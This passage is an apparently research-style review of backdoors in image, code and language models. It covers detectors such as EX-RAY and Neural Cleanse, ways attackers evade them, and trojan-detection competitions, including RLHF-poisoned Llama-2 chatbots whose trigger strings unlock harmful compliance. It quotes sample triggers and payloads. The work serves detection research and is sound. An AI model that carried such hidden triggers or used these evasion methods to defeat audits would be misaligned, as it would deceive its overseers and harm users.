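2. Find the smallest set of neurons such that exchanging their values between a V image and a T image makes the network exchange its two answers. Record the set as a list M₁, which gives each neuron a value from 0 (leave alone) to 1 (exchange fully).
3. Do the same with V images and copies of them that carry the trigger. This gives a second list, M₂.
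4. Call the trigger natural if the lists overlap enough, that is, if Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂). Here β is a threshold between 0 and 1, and the sums run over all neurons.
5. If they do not, check whether each list can do the other's job. If exchanging the M₁ neurons also swaps the answers for clean and triggered images, and exchanging the M₂ neurons swaps them for V and T, each in more than 80% of cases, the trigger still counts as natural.

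The model passes if all its triggers are natural. For the two octagons, both lists should contain neurons that respond to the central symbol. In one of the backdoored models, where the planted trigger was a purple polygon, the two lists had little in common.

The exchange must work in both directions because a trigger can hide features of the victim class as well as add features of the target class. When Liu and colleagues tried a one-directional version on a clean model, the lists shared only one neuron, even though the trigger was natural.

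EX-RAY uses the normal difference between two of the suspect model's classes as its reference. It needs a few clean images of each class, but not the set of clean models that some other detectors require.

The table shows what happened when Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY to ABS. "Polygon" means a planted patch, and "filter" means a planted photo filter.

| TrojAI round and trigger | Backdoored models caught, ABS alone | Caught with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | Flagged with EX-RAY |
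|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare backdoors are. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 models, of which 10 have planted patches, and the rates from round 2 apply. ABS alone would catch about nine of the 10 and wrongly flag about 390 clean models. With EX-RAY it would catch about seven and wrongly flag about 34. A platform that investigates every alarm by hand would probably prefer the second result, even though it would miss about two more backdoors.

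### Where EX-RAY fails

Liu and colleagues examined one false positive and one false negative. In a clean model, two signs looked so alike that almost any small disturbance turned one into the other. The trigger that ABS found did not resemble the real difference between the signs, so EX-RAY failed to dismiss it. In a backdoored model, the victim and target signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified the trigger as a natural feature and passed the model.

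An attacker can cause the second error on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 model with an extra objective that made triggered images produce internal activity like that of the target class. At the strongest setting that still gave a usable model, the backdoor worked on 97% of images. ABS with EX-RAY still caught the model, but it also flagged 13 of 20 clean models, up from none at the weakest setting. The clean models had not changed, so the extra false alarms presumably came from loosening the test enough to catch the backdoored one. The attack lowered the model's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which a user with a good benchmark might notice.

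EX-RAY therefore measures whether a trigger resembles the difference between two classes. This is useful evidence of whether the trigger was planted only if attackers choose triggers that do not resemble such a difference, as was the case for most of the TrojAI triggers.

### Universal triggers in text models

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues presented phrases such as "zoning tapping fiennes" as attacks on clean models. Tao and colleagues found similar phrases with PICCOLO and DBS, two tools for recovering planted triggers, and called them natural backdoors. In each of the 14 text classifiers they tested, ten words or fewer changed more than 80% of predictions. In one film-review classifier, a single word changed the prediction for 84.78% of reviews. In classifiers that sort news articles into four topics, two to six words succeeded more than 90% of the time.

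Models that generate text have so far given weaker results. A June 2026 study of code models by Chen and colleagues covered 44 combinations of model, task and target output. They tested CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on finding defects, searching for code, summarising it and repairing it, but tested StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder only on summarising. They searched for triggers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 refinement of the word-swapping method that Wallace and colleagues used.

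The triggers are variable or function names made of several tokens. In one example, renaming `device_id` to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made CodeBERT classify defective C code as sound. In another, changing `id` to `jupyter_eid` made StarCoder describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project.

Triggers found in untampered models had success rates of 2.8% to 73.8% for defect detection, but only 1.0% to 22.4% for summaries and repairs. The rates for StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder were between 2.6% and 10.4%. Planted backdoors had success rates of almost 100% for defect detection in all three models tested.

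Chen and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are prevalent in code models. Most of their triggers would not count under the definition by Tao and colleagues, which requires a trigger to work on most inputs of a class. In the 38 combinations for which they report a success rate, only three triggers worked more than half the time. These rates are lower bounds, however, because the search considered only valid names, and a less restricted search might find triggers that work more often.

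They also tested GPT-3.5, whose weights are not public. They trained a small model to imitate its summaries, searched that model for triggers, and tried three of them on GPT-3.5. One worked, in 12% of cases. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder they tested had only 1 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to the largest current models.

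A clean model can have many such triggers. Chen and colleagues repeated their search on CodeBERT, each time excluding the tokens of triggers they had already found. They kept finding new triggers that were, on average, about as effective as those from a single search. An auditor who removes one natural trigger should therefore expect others to remain.

### Natural backdoors and universal perturbations

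Chen and colleagues consider natural backdoors and universal adversarial perturbations different in kind because they have different causes. In their view, searching for a natural backdoor only reveals a shortcut the model has already learned.

To test this, they measured how unevenly each token in the training data was distributed between the target label and the rest. They called a token biased if its association with the target was more than three standard deviations above the average. Each trigger they analysed for code search and summaries contained at least one biased token, and deleting it weakened the trigger much more than deleting other tokens did. For example, the trigger `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` moves code up the results for searches about files. With the full trigger, the code appeared on average 31% of the way down the list, compared with 41% when "filename" was removed.

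Two of their other results support the opposite view. The five most biased tokens, used together as a trigger without optimisation, did only slightly better than five random tokens, so much of the effect must come from the particular combination that the optimisation finds, as in a perturbation. The trigger that made CodeBERT misclassify the defect also has little basis in the data for that task. Of about 27,000 code samples, two contain "Token", seven contain "Operation" and none contains "Choice". The model could have learned these associations during its earlier general training, but Chen and colleagues do not show that it did.

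The image results make the distinction even less clear. Tao and colleagues limit the largest change a blended overlay can make to any pixel, which is also how researchers usually limit universal perturbations. Their overlays differ in having a looser limit and a target class, though an attacker can also give a universal perturbation a target class.

The difference is better understood as one of degree. A found trigger can get some of its effect from regularities in the data and some from the optimisation, and deleting its tokens one by one roughly shows how much each source contributes. To establish a difference in kind, researchers would need to remove the bias from the training data, retrain the model and check whether the trigger stops working. Chen and colleagues deleted tokens from the trigger but did not change the training data.

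### Why ordinary training produces triggers

The simplest cause of these triggers is that some classes are similar. Liu and colleagues found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that makes a clean ImageNet classifier label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch contains what look like a junco's eyes and beak. Any classifier that separates these birds has to respond to such details, so training it to ignore the trigger would probably harm accuracy.

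Other triggers seem to come from quirks of a dataset. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tried them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. Changing how one network was trained made less difference. Smaller training batches lowered success by around 20 percentage points, but the triggers still worked on roughly half the images or more. Chen and colleagues varied seven training settings for CodeBERT, and success stayed at around 40%.

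Tao and colleagues suspect that the classifiers learn the same low-level features, which help them classify the dataset but have little to do with the objects in the pictures. This fits the 2019 account of non-robust features. Models trained on the same data would tend to learn the same features, which would explain why the triggers transfer between them.

In text, the suspected cause is usually a spurious correlation, in which a word often appears with a label in the training data without being a good reason for it. The triggers for code summaries show how hard it is to tell which correlations are spurious. The trigger that makes CodeBERT write "close" contains the words "close" and "Close", and those for "open", "read" and "write" follow the same pattern. Programmers usually choose names that describe what their code does, so a model that relies on names will usually be right.

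Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between such features and legitimate ones is not always clear. Their example is `strcpy`, a C function that often causes security flaws, so its presence is a sensible reason to suspect a defect. They say the problem is a model's abnormally strong reliance on a feature, but deciding what is abnormal again requires a clean reference.

### How sure anyone can be that the models were clean

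Tao and colleagues define a normally trained model as one with clean data and a standard training procedure, but they downloaded their models without checking how each was made. Someone could have poisoned a public dataset before its users collected it. The transfer of triggers between models does not rule this out, because a poisoned dataset would affect every model trained on it.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned some of their models themselves, so they controlled only the last stage of those models' training. They cite earlier work showing that a backdoor in a pretrained code model can survive fine-tuning on clean data.

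The TrojAI models provide better evidence. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the images in the early rounds were synthetic traffic signs placed on road backgrounds, and the organisers decided which models to poison. Hidden poisoning therefore probably does not explain natural triggers in the clean models, especially where the trigger copies a visible difference between two signs.

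These results make it reasonable to believe that most triggers in downloaded models are natural too, but they cannot establish whether a trigger in a particular model is. If some of the supposedly clean models contain unnoticed backdoors, a detector tested on them will appear to raise more false alarms than it really does.

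## What trojan-finding competitions showed

Someone who finds a trigger in a downloaded model usually cannot check whether anyone planted it, but competition organisers can because they plant the backdoors themselves. The main competitions set different tasks, and each gave entrants some help that a real auditor would not have.

| Competition | Task | Question it mainly tests | Help that an auditor usually lacks |
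|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, from 2019 | Tell clean models from backdoored ones | Was the model tampered with? | Labelled examples of similar models |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 | The same, for backdoors made hard to detect, plus locating the trigger | Was the model tampered with? | 1,000 labelled networks of the same kinds |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | Recover the planted triggers | Is this trigger the planted one? | Every payload, 200 of the triggers and the original weights |
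| Human-feedback contest, 2024 | Find the text that makes a chatbot most harmful | Does the planted trigger give its owner extra power? | The type of payload, a scoring model and four sibling models |
| Jane Street puzzle, 2026 | Find both trigger and payload | Is this trigger the planted one? | Certainty that each model has a backdoor |

### How the 2023 challenge worked

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used two Pythia language models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The organisers fine-tuned each to respond to 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. Each trigger was a complete prompt, often an innocent sentence. One of them, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", made the model write a Linux command that weakens the computer's login restrictions.

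Entrants received the backdoored model, the original Pythia weights, the text of all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the remaining 800 triggers and could submit 20 guesses per payload.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, set out the two scores. Both use BLEU, a measure of how many runs of one to four words two texts have in common:

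- The elicitation score compares what the model writes after each guess with the intended payload. Any text that produces the payload counts.
- Recall compares the guesses with the planted triggers. For each planted trigger y, the organisers take the closest guess x for the same payload, and then they average over all planted triggers:

recall = average over y of max over x of BLEU(x, y).

The final ranking averaged the scores for producing payloads and recovering triggers, so an entrant who produced every payload but recovered triggers no better than chance could still score almost 60%.

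### Payloads without the planted triggers

*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes an entry that won the contest for the smaller model and came second for the larger. The entry used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the gradient-guided word-swapping search, with a different objective.

The usual objective averages the loss over all the tokens of the payload. Suppose a payload has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.05. The average loss is the same as if all ten had a probability of about 0.73. But a model that always writes the most likely next token would produce the payload in the second case and almost certainly go wrong in the first. Straznickas and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the least likely token, by minimising

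(1/ω) log[(1/n) Σ exp(ω ℓᵢ)],

where ℓᵢ is the loss on token i, n is the number of tokens and ω controls how much the worst token counts. Separately, tuning the search's settings cut the average time per payload from 120 to 17 seconds.

The table gives the percentages that Maloyan and colleagues report for the smaller model. UAT is the 2019 method of Wallace and colleagues.

| Method | Elicitation | Recall |
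|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 5.2 | 10.5 |
| GBDA | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| UAT | 3.0 | 13.1 |
| GCG, standard version | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| ARCA | 35.8 | 7.7 |
| GCG, winning team | 98.7 | 16.7 |

Straznickas and colleagues reported final elicitation scores of 97% and 98% for the two models. They had measured 100% on their own computers and attributed the difference to rounding. Other leading teams scored about as well.

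No entrant scored above 17% on recall, and random guesses scored about 14% to 16% because they happened to share words with the planted triggers. An entrant could therefore score almost 100% on elicitation while knowing essentially nothing about what the organisers had planted.

*My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* describes Suri's attempt to improve recall. The example triggers had very low perplexity, meaning that the model assigned the text a high probability. Suri therefore collected more working triggers than the contest required and submitted the 20 with the lowest perplexity for each payload. Recall rose from around 13% to 16%, which is still no better than guessing.

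Recall is a strict measure because a guess that paraphrases the trigger scores close to zero. But the triggers planted in this contest were particular strings with no shared meaning that would explain the payload, so a paraphrase could capture little. Exact recovery is also useful in practice because, as Suri points out, an investigator who knew the exact triggers could trace them to the poisoned text on the internet and exclude that source from future training data.

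### Starting the search at the planted trigger

If the planted trigger were the best way to produce its payload, a good enough search should find that trigger. Straznickas and colleagues tested the weaker claim that the planted trigger is a local optimum, meaning that no small change to it makes the payload more likely. They started GCG at the smaller model's planted triggers and checked whether it moved away from them.

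In the final model, the search did not move away from about 33% of the planted triggers. In an earlier model, which the organisers supplied for the development phase, the figure was only 5.5%. For the other triggers, the search found a nearby text that produced the payload more reliably than the planted trigger.

After 50 steps, each with 512 candidate changes, the loss on the payload had fallen by 30% in the final model and 70% in the development model. If a planted trigger gave its payload a probability of 0.5, these reductions would raise that probability to about 0.62 and 0.81, respectively.

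Recall was poor largely because a search that maximises the payload's probability would usually move away from the planted trigger even if it started there, so a search that starts elsewhere is unlikely to stop at it. Straznickas et al. and Maloyan et al. both tried objectives designed to favour the planted triggers, without success.

The test also cannot pick out the planted trigger from a list of candidates. A search that runs until it stops improving ends at a local optimum, so a trigger found by search would often pass the test when the planted one fails. Straznickas and colleagues instead use the test to measure how tightly a backdoor was inserted. A tight backdoor responds better to its own trigger than to anything nearby, and by this measure the backdoors in the final model were much tighter than those in the development model.

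### The shortcut between payloads

Straznickas and colleagues could often find a payload's trigger much faster by starting from the known trigger for a completely unrelated payload than by starting from random tokens or ordinary text. This sometimes took only one to three steps, and they could not explain why.

Suri also noticed that when a search targeted one payload, the model would sometimes print another, such as a command that formats a disk. Starting searches from known triggers instead of a row of exclamation marks raised Suri's overall score from around 20 to around 30.

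Straznickas and colleagues wonder whether training created an internal structure that connects the backdoors. The model may have learned a general tendency to print one of the 100 payloads, with the details of the prompt determining which. In that case, many of the unplanned triggers would be side effects of the tampering rather than ordinary weaknesses of Pythia.

Running GCG on the original, untouched Pythia would show whether the backdoors made the search easier. If GCG could make that model print the same payloads just as quickly, the backdoors would have contributed little. If it took far longer, the triggers found in the trojaned model would be evidence of tampering, even though they look nothing like the planted ones. Entrants had the original weights, but neither score required this comparison.

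The results are harder to interpret because the organisers had trained the final models to resist standard searches such as PEZ and GCG. This training probably explains why planted triggers were local optima more often in those models than in the development model, and it may also explain why GCG with standard settings did so badly. The 33% figure therefore applies to one way of inserting backdoors and provides little evidence about planted triggers in general. According to Straznickas and colleagues, the same training also prevented them from working out what the organisers had changed inside the model.

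The contest also does not show that tampering is undetectable, because entrants knew from the start that the models had backdoors. Straznickas and colleagues expect detecting corruption to be much easier than recovering the exact trigger. They also expect recovery to be harder outside a contest, where nobody supplies the payloads, sample triggers and original weights.

### Telling clean networks from backdoored ones

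TrojAI and the 2022 challenge both tested whether entrants could detect tampering. In TrojAI's second to fourth rounds, ABS alone classified between 44% and 71% of models correctly. Adding the EX-RAY check by Liu and colleagues raised this to between 81% and 88%.

The organisers of the 2022 challenge wanted to know whether detectors would still work if the attacker tried to evade them. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe building the backdoored networks by fine-tuning clean image classifiers to respond to a trigger, with a penalty for becoming unlike clean networks. They also trained the backdoored networks to behave normally when shown an incorrect trigger. The main track had 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored, and entrants could train their detectors on a third of the 3,000, which were labelled as clean or backdoored.

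The organisers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 50%. Neural Cleanse scored 73.7%, and two other established detectors scored about 63%. The winning team scored 99.98%.

In a separate track, entrants built backdoored networks that had to misclassify more than 97% of images containing the trigger. MNTD, a detector that learns from examples, did no better than chance on the best of these, even though the organisers had trained it on the same networks. For the final round, the organisers used one of the winning methods to make new networks. Three established detectors scored between 49% and 60% on them, while the two best entrants' detectors scored 100%.

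Khilar's attacker beat a known detector by training against it. Here, defenders beat a known attack by studying the backdoored models it produced, so in both cases the side that moved last won. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor which evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to find. Their results don't conflict with the cryptographic proofs, because none of these backdoors was proven undetectable.

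The best results came from surprisingly simple methods. The team that won the main track calculated summary statistics for the weights in each layer and fitted a simple model to them. This can work only if the auditor has many clean and backdoored networks with the same design and training data. The organisers also made the backdoored networks by training clean ones further, so if the clean networks had no comparable extra training, the model could have detected traces of that training rather than the backdoor.

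Finding the trigger was harder than detecting the backdoor. Another track supplied only backdoored networks and asked for the position and shape of the trigger patch. The score was the area where the predicted and true patches overlapped, divided by the total area they covered. The winner averaged 28.4%, the score two patches of equal size would get if they shared about 44% of their area. By contrast, the best team identified the target class in 98.6% of networks. An auditor with such tools would know that someone had tampered with the network and what the backdoor does, but would have only a rough idea of the trigger.

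### Backdoors planted through human feedback

The 2024 contest compared planted triggers with the best triggers entrants could find. The organisers backdoored five copies of Llama-2, a chatbot model with 7 billion parameters, during reinforcement learning from human feedback (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). In this stage of training, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The organisers simulated a malicious rater who adds a secret string to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as better. They poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong.

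Each model had its own trigger, such as "SpyL4bb" or "ILoveAppleJuice", that made it comply with any request when added to the end. Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible, as measured by a separate model that gave lower scores to more harmful answers.

The table shows the average scores in the final test. The last column gives the best entry's effect as a share of the planted trigger's effect.

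| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | Best entry | Share of planted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | 66% |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | 98% |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | 123% |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | 98% |

Across 12 submissions, only one string, from the winning team TML, outperformed the planted trigger for the same model. It shared no tokens with that trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice". Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and found "GlobalWarmingIsReal" for the fifth model, missing only the final exclamation mark.

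These results look very different from those of 2023, when nobody recovered the planted text. But the two best teams relied on comparing several related models, which an auditor could rarely do. All five models started from the same Llama-2 weights but had different triggers, so entrants could compare their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens and that training adjusts. Tokens from the trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so their embeddings should change more than most.

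TML listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most between the suspect model and each of the other four, and kept only those on all four lists. For four of the models, this reduced a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Mitka's comparison for the fifth model picked out "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organisers had announced that some triggers were readable English without spaces, and Mitka guessed the missing pieces.

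Teams therefore recovered the triggers mainly by comparing weights, and much less by searching for the most effective strings. The third-placed team searched for effective strings without comparing embeddings and scored a total of −20.4, compared with −33.4 for TML and −37.7 for the planted triggers.

Rando and colleagues describe planted backdoors as a strong upper bound on a model's undesired behaviour, but the result for the fourth model shows that this bound can be exceeded. TML found the winning string for that model by searching for text that made its standard refusal less likely, which is also a common way to attack chatbots without backdoors. The string may therefore exploit an ordinary weakness. Testing it on a chatbot with the same training but no poisoned data would help settle this, but the contest's baseline scores all came from poisoned models.

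The planted triggers for the other four models gave their owner an advantage over every entrant, but the advantage was large only in the first model. It would probably be larger over a typical outsider, who would not have the sibling models. But an attacker who controls much less than 25% of the feedback might produce a weaker backdoor.

### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released a puzzle without telling entrants the payloads, which made it closer to a real audit. The puzzle included three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and a warm-up model with about 7 billion. Entrants could download the weights, and Jane Street provided online access to the large models' answers and internal activity.

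*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up. The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of π, which made it write out the golden ratio in words. Three entrants solved the first of the three large models. It worked out the next board when prompted with a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. Nobody identified the backdoors in the other two, and Jane Street did not reveal them.

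*Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), which ran auditing games with tampered models, also found that auditing language models effectively required hints about the kind of misbehaviour to look for. With image classifiers, methods based on adversarial attacks identified the tampered model every time, but they used hints too.

Without such hints, several entrants solved the warm-up by comparing it with the original model, which they had identified as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They exaggerated the difference between the two sets of weights:

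W(α) = W_original + α(W_suspect − W_original).

Setting α to 1 gives the suspect model. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that when α was around 5, the model began reciting the golden ratio without the trigger. Once entrants knew the payload, they could look for prompts that produced it.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* used GCG to find short triggers such as "(pi extraordinarily". These share no text with the digits of π, so they would have scored close to zero on the 2023 recall metric, but they clearly point to the right subject. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that Jane Street said the backdoor was broader than intended and often responded to general mentions of pi. One entrant took the large number of working prompts as a reason to doubt having found the real trigger.

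Comparing weights also revealed the backdoor in the first large model. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* subtracted the original DeepSeek weights from the model's and looked for the tokens most closely aligned with the main changes in the early layers. Many of these tokens contained "O" or ".O", and grids of these characters triggered the Game of Life. The behaviour disappeared when "Solve this:" came before the grid, or when the grid used X instead of O.

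### False leads in the puzzle

Kruger announced solutions to all three large models in March and conceded in May that they were all wrong. Kruger's proposed trigger for the first model was the line "Current date: October 2025". With it, the model obeyed a request to repeat "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused. Kruger also tried six other months of 2025 and October of three other years, but none had this effect.

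Kruger now attributes this narrow response to the model's ordinary tendency to play along with a prompt, although it looks like the effect of a planted trigger. Kruger's comparison of weights had also turned up the "O" and "." tokens, but Kruger dismissed them as noise and pursued "October" instead.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes another entrant's finding that the line "Current year: 2025." made the same model write less secure password-checking code. Changing the year to 2026 removed the effect, but "Hello." had the same effect as the original line. The entrant's best candidate for the second model also worked on the first model, so it failed a different check. Checks like these help reject false leads, but Kruger's case shows that a lead can pass several and still be wrong.

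The most careful check compared the backdoored models with the original DeepSeek-V3. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports a suspected payload for each large model, found by exaggerating selected weight changes. The first model's was endless repetition of "ODE". GCG found triggers for these payloads in the backdoored models, but no reliable ones in the original. It also did worse when the payloads were swapped between models.

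The answer for the first model was wrong, since its planted payload was the Game of Life. The entrants had chosen payloads that the altered weights already favoured, so these were unsurprisingly harder to produce in the original model. Their comparison is reasonable evidence that the models differed from the original, but it did not identify what Jane Street had planted.

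## Whether planted triggers are smaller, stronger or more robust

Many detectors assume that planted triggers differ measurably from natural ones, such as by being smaller, working more often, surviving more alteration, carrying over to more images, or being easier to learn in training. Experiments support some of these assumptions for particular attacks, but natural triggers can have the same properties, and attackers can often design planted triggers that lack them.

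### How Neural Cleanse measures size

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), start from a simple bound. If a 16-pixel patch sends every image to class t, then the smallest patch that does so has at most 16 pixels. The method therefore runs trigger inversion for every class and looks for one unusually small trigger:

1. For each class t, find the mask m and pattern δ that minimise the average of ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m| over clean images. Here x′ is an image with the trigger applied, f is the network, ℓ is its error when the desired answer is t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The program adjusts λ so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of images to t.
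2. Find the median size across classes, then the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class is |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD). Flag a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve.

Suppose the trigger sizes for a model's ten classes are 16, 58, 61, 64, 66, 68, 70, 73, 75 and 79. The median is 67 and the MAD is 6. The smallest trigger is 51 below the median, so its index is 51 ÷ (1.4826 × 6), or about 5.7. No other class scores above 1.4. If someone planted a 16-pixel patch in this model, Neural Cleanse has found the right class.

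Now suppose that nobody tampered with the model, but many of its training pictures of aeroplanes share a small bright marking, which the network has learned as a cue. If the search finds a 16-pixel patch for "aeroplane" and the other nine sizes are unchanged, the index is again 5.7. The formula uses only the ten sizes, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger that worked almost perfectly for a class that nobody had poisoned. A trigger it recovered from a CIFAR-10 model looked like an aeroplane and made the model classify images as "airplane".

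### When the size test fails

In the original experiments, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. Two of the backdoored models came from the same clean one, so the test included only five clean models, too few to estimate a false positive rate. If the sizes in a clean ten-class model followed a bell curve, at least one class would cross the threshold about 20% of the time.

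In a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse also flagged 23 classes that nobody had targeted. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that these warnings are useful because the flagged classes are more vulnerable than the others. Their argument supports using Neural Cleanse to find vulnerable classes, but not to detect tampering.

An attacker can avoid detection by using a larger trigger. In the ten-class example, a target class that needed 55 pixels instead of 16 would score only 1.3. In a traffic-sign model, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the target class no longer stood out once the planted square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. An attacker can also avoid detection by planting backdoors in many classes, because small triggers are then no longer unusual. With more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes affected, the outlier test became unreliable,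 although the search still recovered the triggers.

Faint triggers are also hard to detect. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adjusts the trigger's opacity, and its target classes scored between 0.09 and 1.76 on six datasets. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), two backdoored CIFAR-10 models scored 0.81 and 1.65 while a clean one scored 1.32, so no threshold could have separated the clean model from both. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, add that methods of this kind assume a fixed pattern, so they miss triggers such as a change in the whole picture's style.

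Researchers still test new attacks against Neural Cleanse, as *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) does. Passing that test shows that an attack doesn't leave one unusually small patch, which is much weaker than showing that the attack is undetectable.

### Planted and found triggers in the same model

The planted trigger is often not the smallest one even in its own model. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared the sizes directly, using the sum of the mask's values:

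| Backdoored model | Planted trigger | Found trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The found triggers worked at least as well as the planted ones, succeeding on more than 97.5% of images. They were also smaller, as expected, because the search penalises size.

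In the first four models, which Wang, Yao and colleagues backdoored by poisoning, the found trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one. In the two Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere and looked different. The attack on those models uses a trigger designed to excite chosen neurons, then retrains the network to link those neurons to the target. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that the attack also affects other neurons, so a wider range of patterns can activate the backdoor.

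### Success rate

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found substitute triggers that worked at least as well as the planted one, even though the attacker had trained the model on the planted one. They first made a suspect classifier less sensitive to small changes by adding random noise to each image, removing it with a second network and taking the most common answer over many attempts. Fooling this smoothed classifier takes larger and more visible changes, which in backdoored models often included dense patches of colour. To make a substitute trigger, a person cropped one of these patches, or copied its main colour into a plain square, and pasted the result onto other images.

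The table shows success rates in percent for classifiers with two and five classes. The attacks differ in how they poison the data.

| Attack | Classes | Planted trigger | New trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.6 | 98.8 |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.6 | 89.2 |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.0 | 99.8 |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Clean label | 2 | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| Clean label | 5 | 59.0 | 67.9 |

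The new triggers outperformed the planted one in all six classifiers, though the comparison favours them somewhat. Sun and colleagues built several new triggers for each classifier, and the 89.2% figure, for example, is for the best one. The planted trigger was an unoptimised square of random colours.

They also planted a trigger in a classifier that separates pandas from aeroplanes, making the trigger black and white so that its colours would not stand out. No obvious coloured patch appeared this time, but two cropped patches that looked nothing like the planted trigger succeeded on 88.6% and 83.0% of images, compared with 75.8% for the planted trigger.

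In a user study of the method with models from TrojAI, participants built triggers that worked on 97% of images in backdoored classifiers and 6% in clean ones, and they judged 89% of the models correctly. This is good evidence that poisoning had created the vulnerabilities they used. It does not rule out triggers in clean classifiers, because Tao and colleagues used a stronger search and found triggers in every model they tried.

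Sun and colleagues conclude that poisoned classifiers have no secret backdoors, because anyone with access to one can build a working trigger. Their experiments cover only patch triggers, and the conclusion does not extend to the signature backdoor, whose triggers outsiders cannot forge.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* compares planted triggers with triggers found by search in five chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers backdoored each chatbot in four ways, so that a trigger made it obey harmful requests. They then searched for short token sequences that made its answers to harmful requests resemble its answers to harmless ones. In 14 of the 20 cases, the best found trigger succeeded more often than the planted one. In Llama-3.1, for example, the planted phrase "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 86.5% of harmful requests and the found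 string "courthouseinement below" worked on 86.8%.

The selection rule partly guarantees this similarity, because the researchers kept a found trigger only if its success rate on the training prompts exceeded 90% of the planted trigger's rate. An auditor who did not know the planted trigger could not apply that rule. The comparison also covers only backdoored chatbots. Similar searches can find triggers that make clean chatbots obey harmful requests, so some of the found triggers may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

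### Tolerance to alteration

The same 2026 work tested "alternative" trigger words, all of them fragments of the planted triggers. The results therefore show how loosely the models learned the trigger, not that unrelated words activate it. In Llama-2, "BadMagic" worked on 35 of 50 harmful requests, "agic" on 26 and "Bad" on 17. In Qwen2.5, "BadMagic" worked on 25 and "gic" on 3. The comparison gives no rate for requests without a trigger, so the lower figures are hard to interpret.

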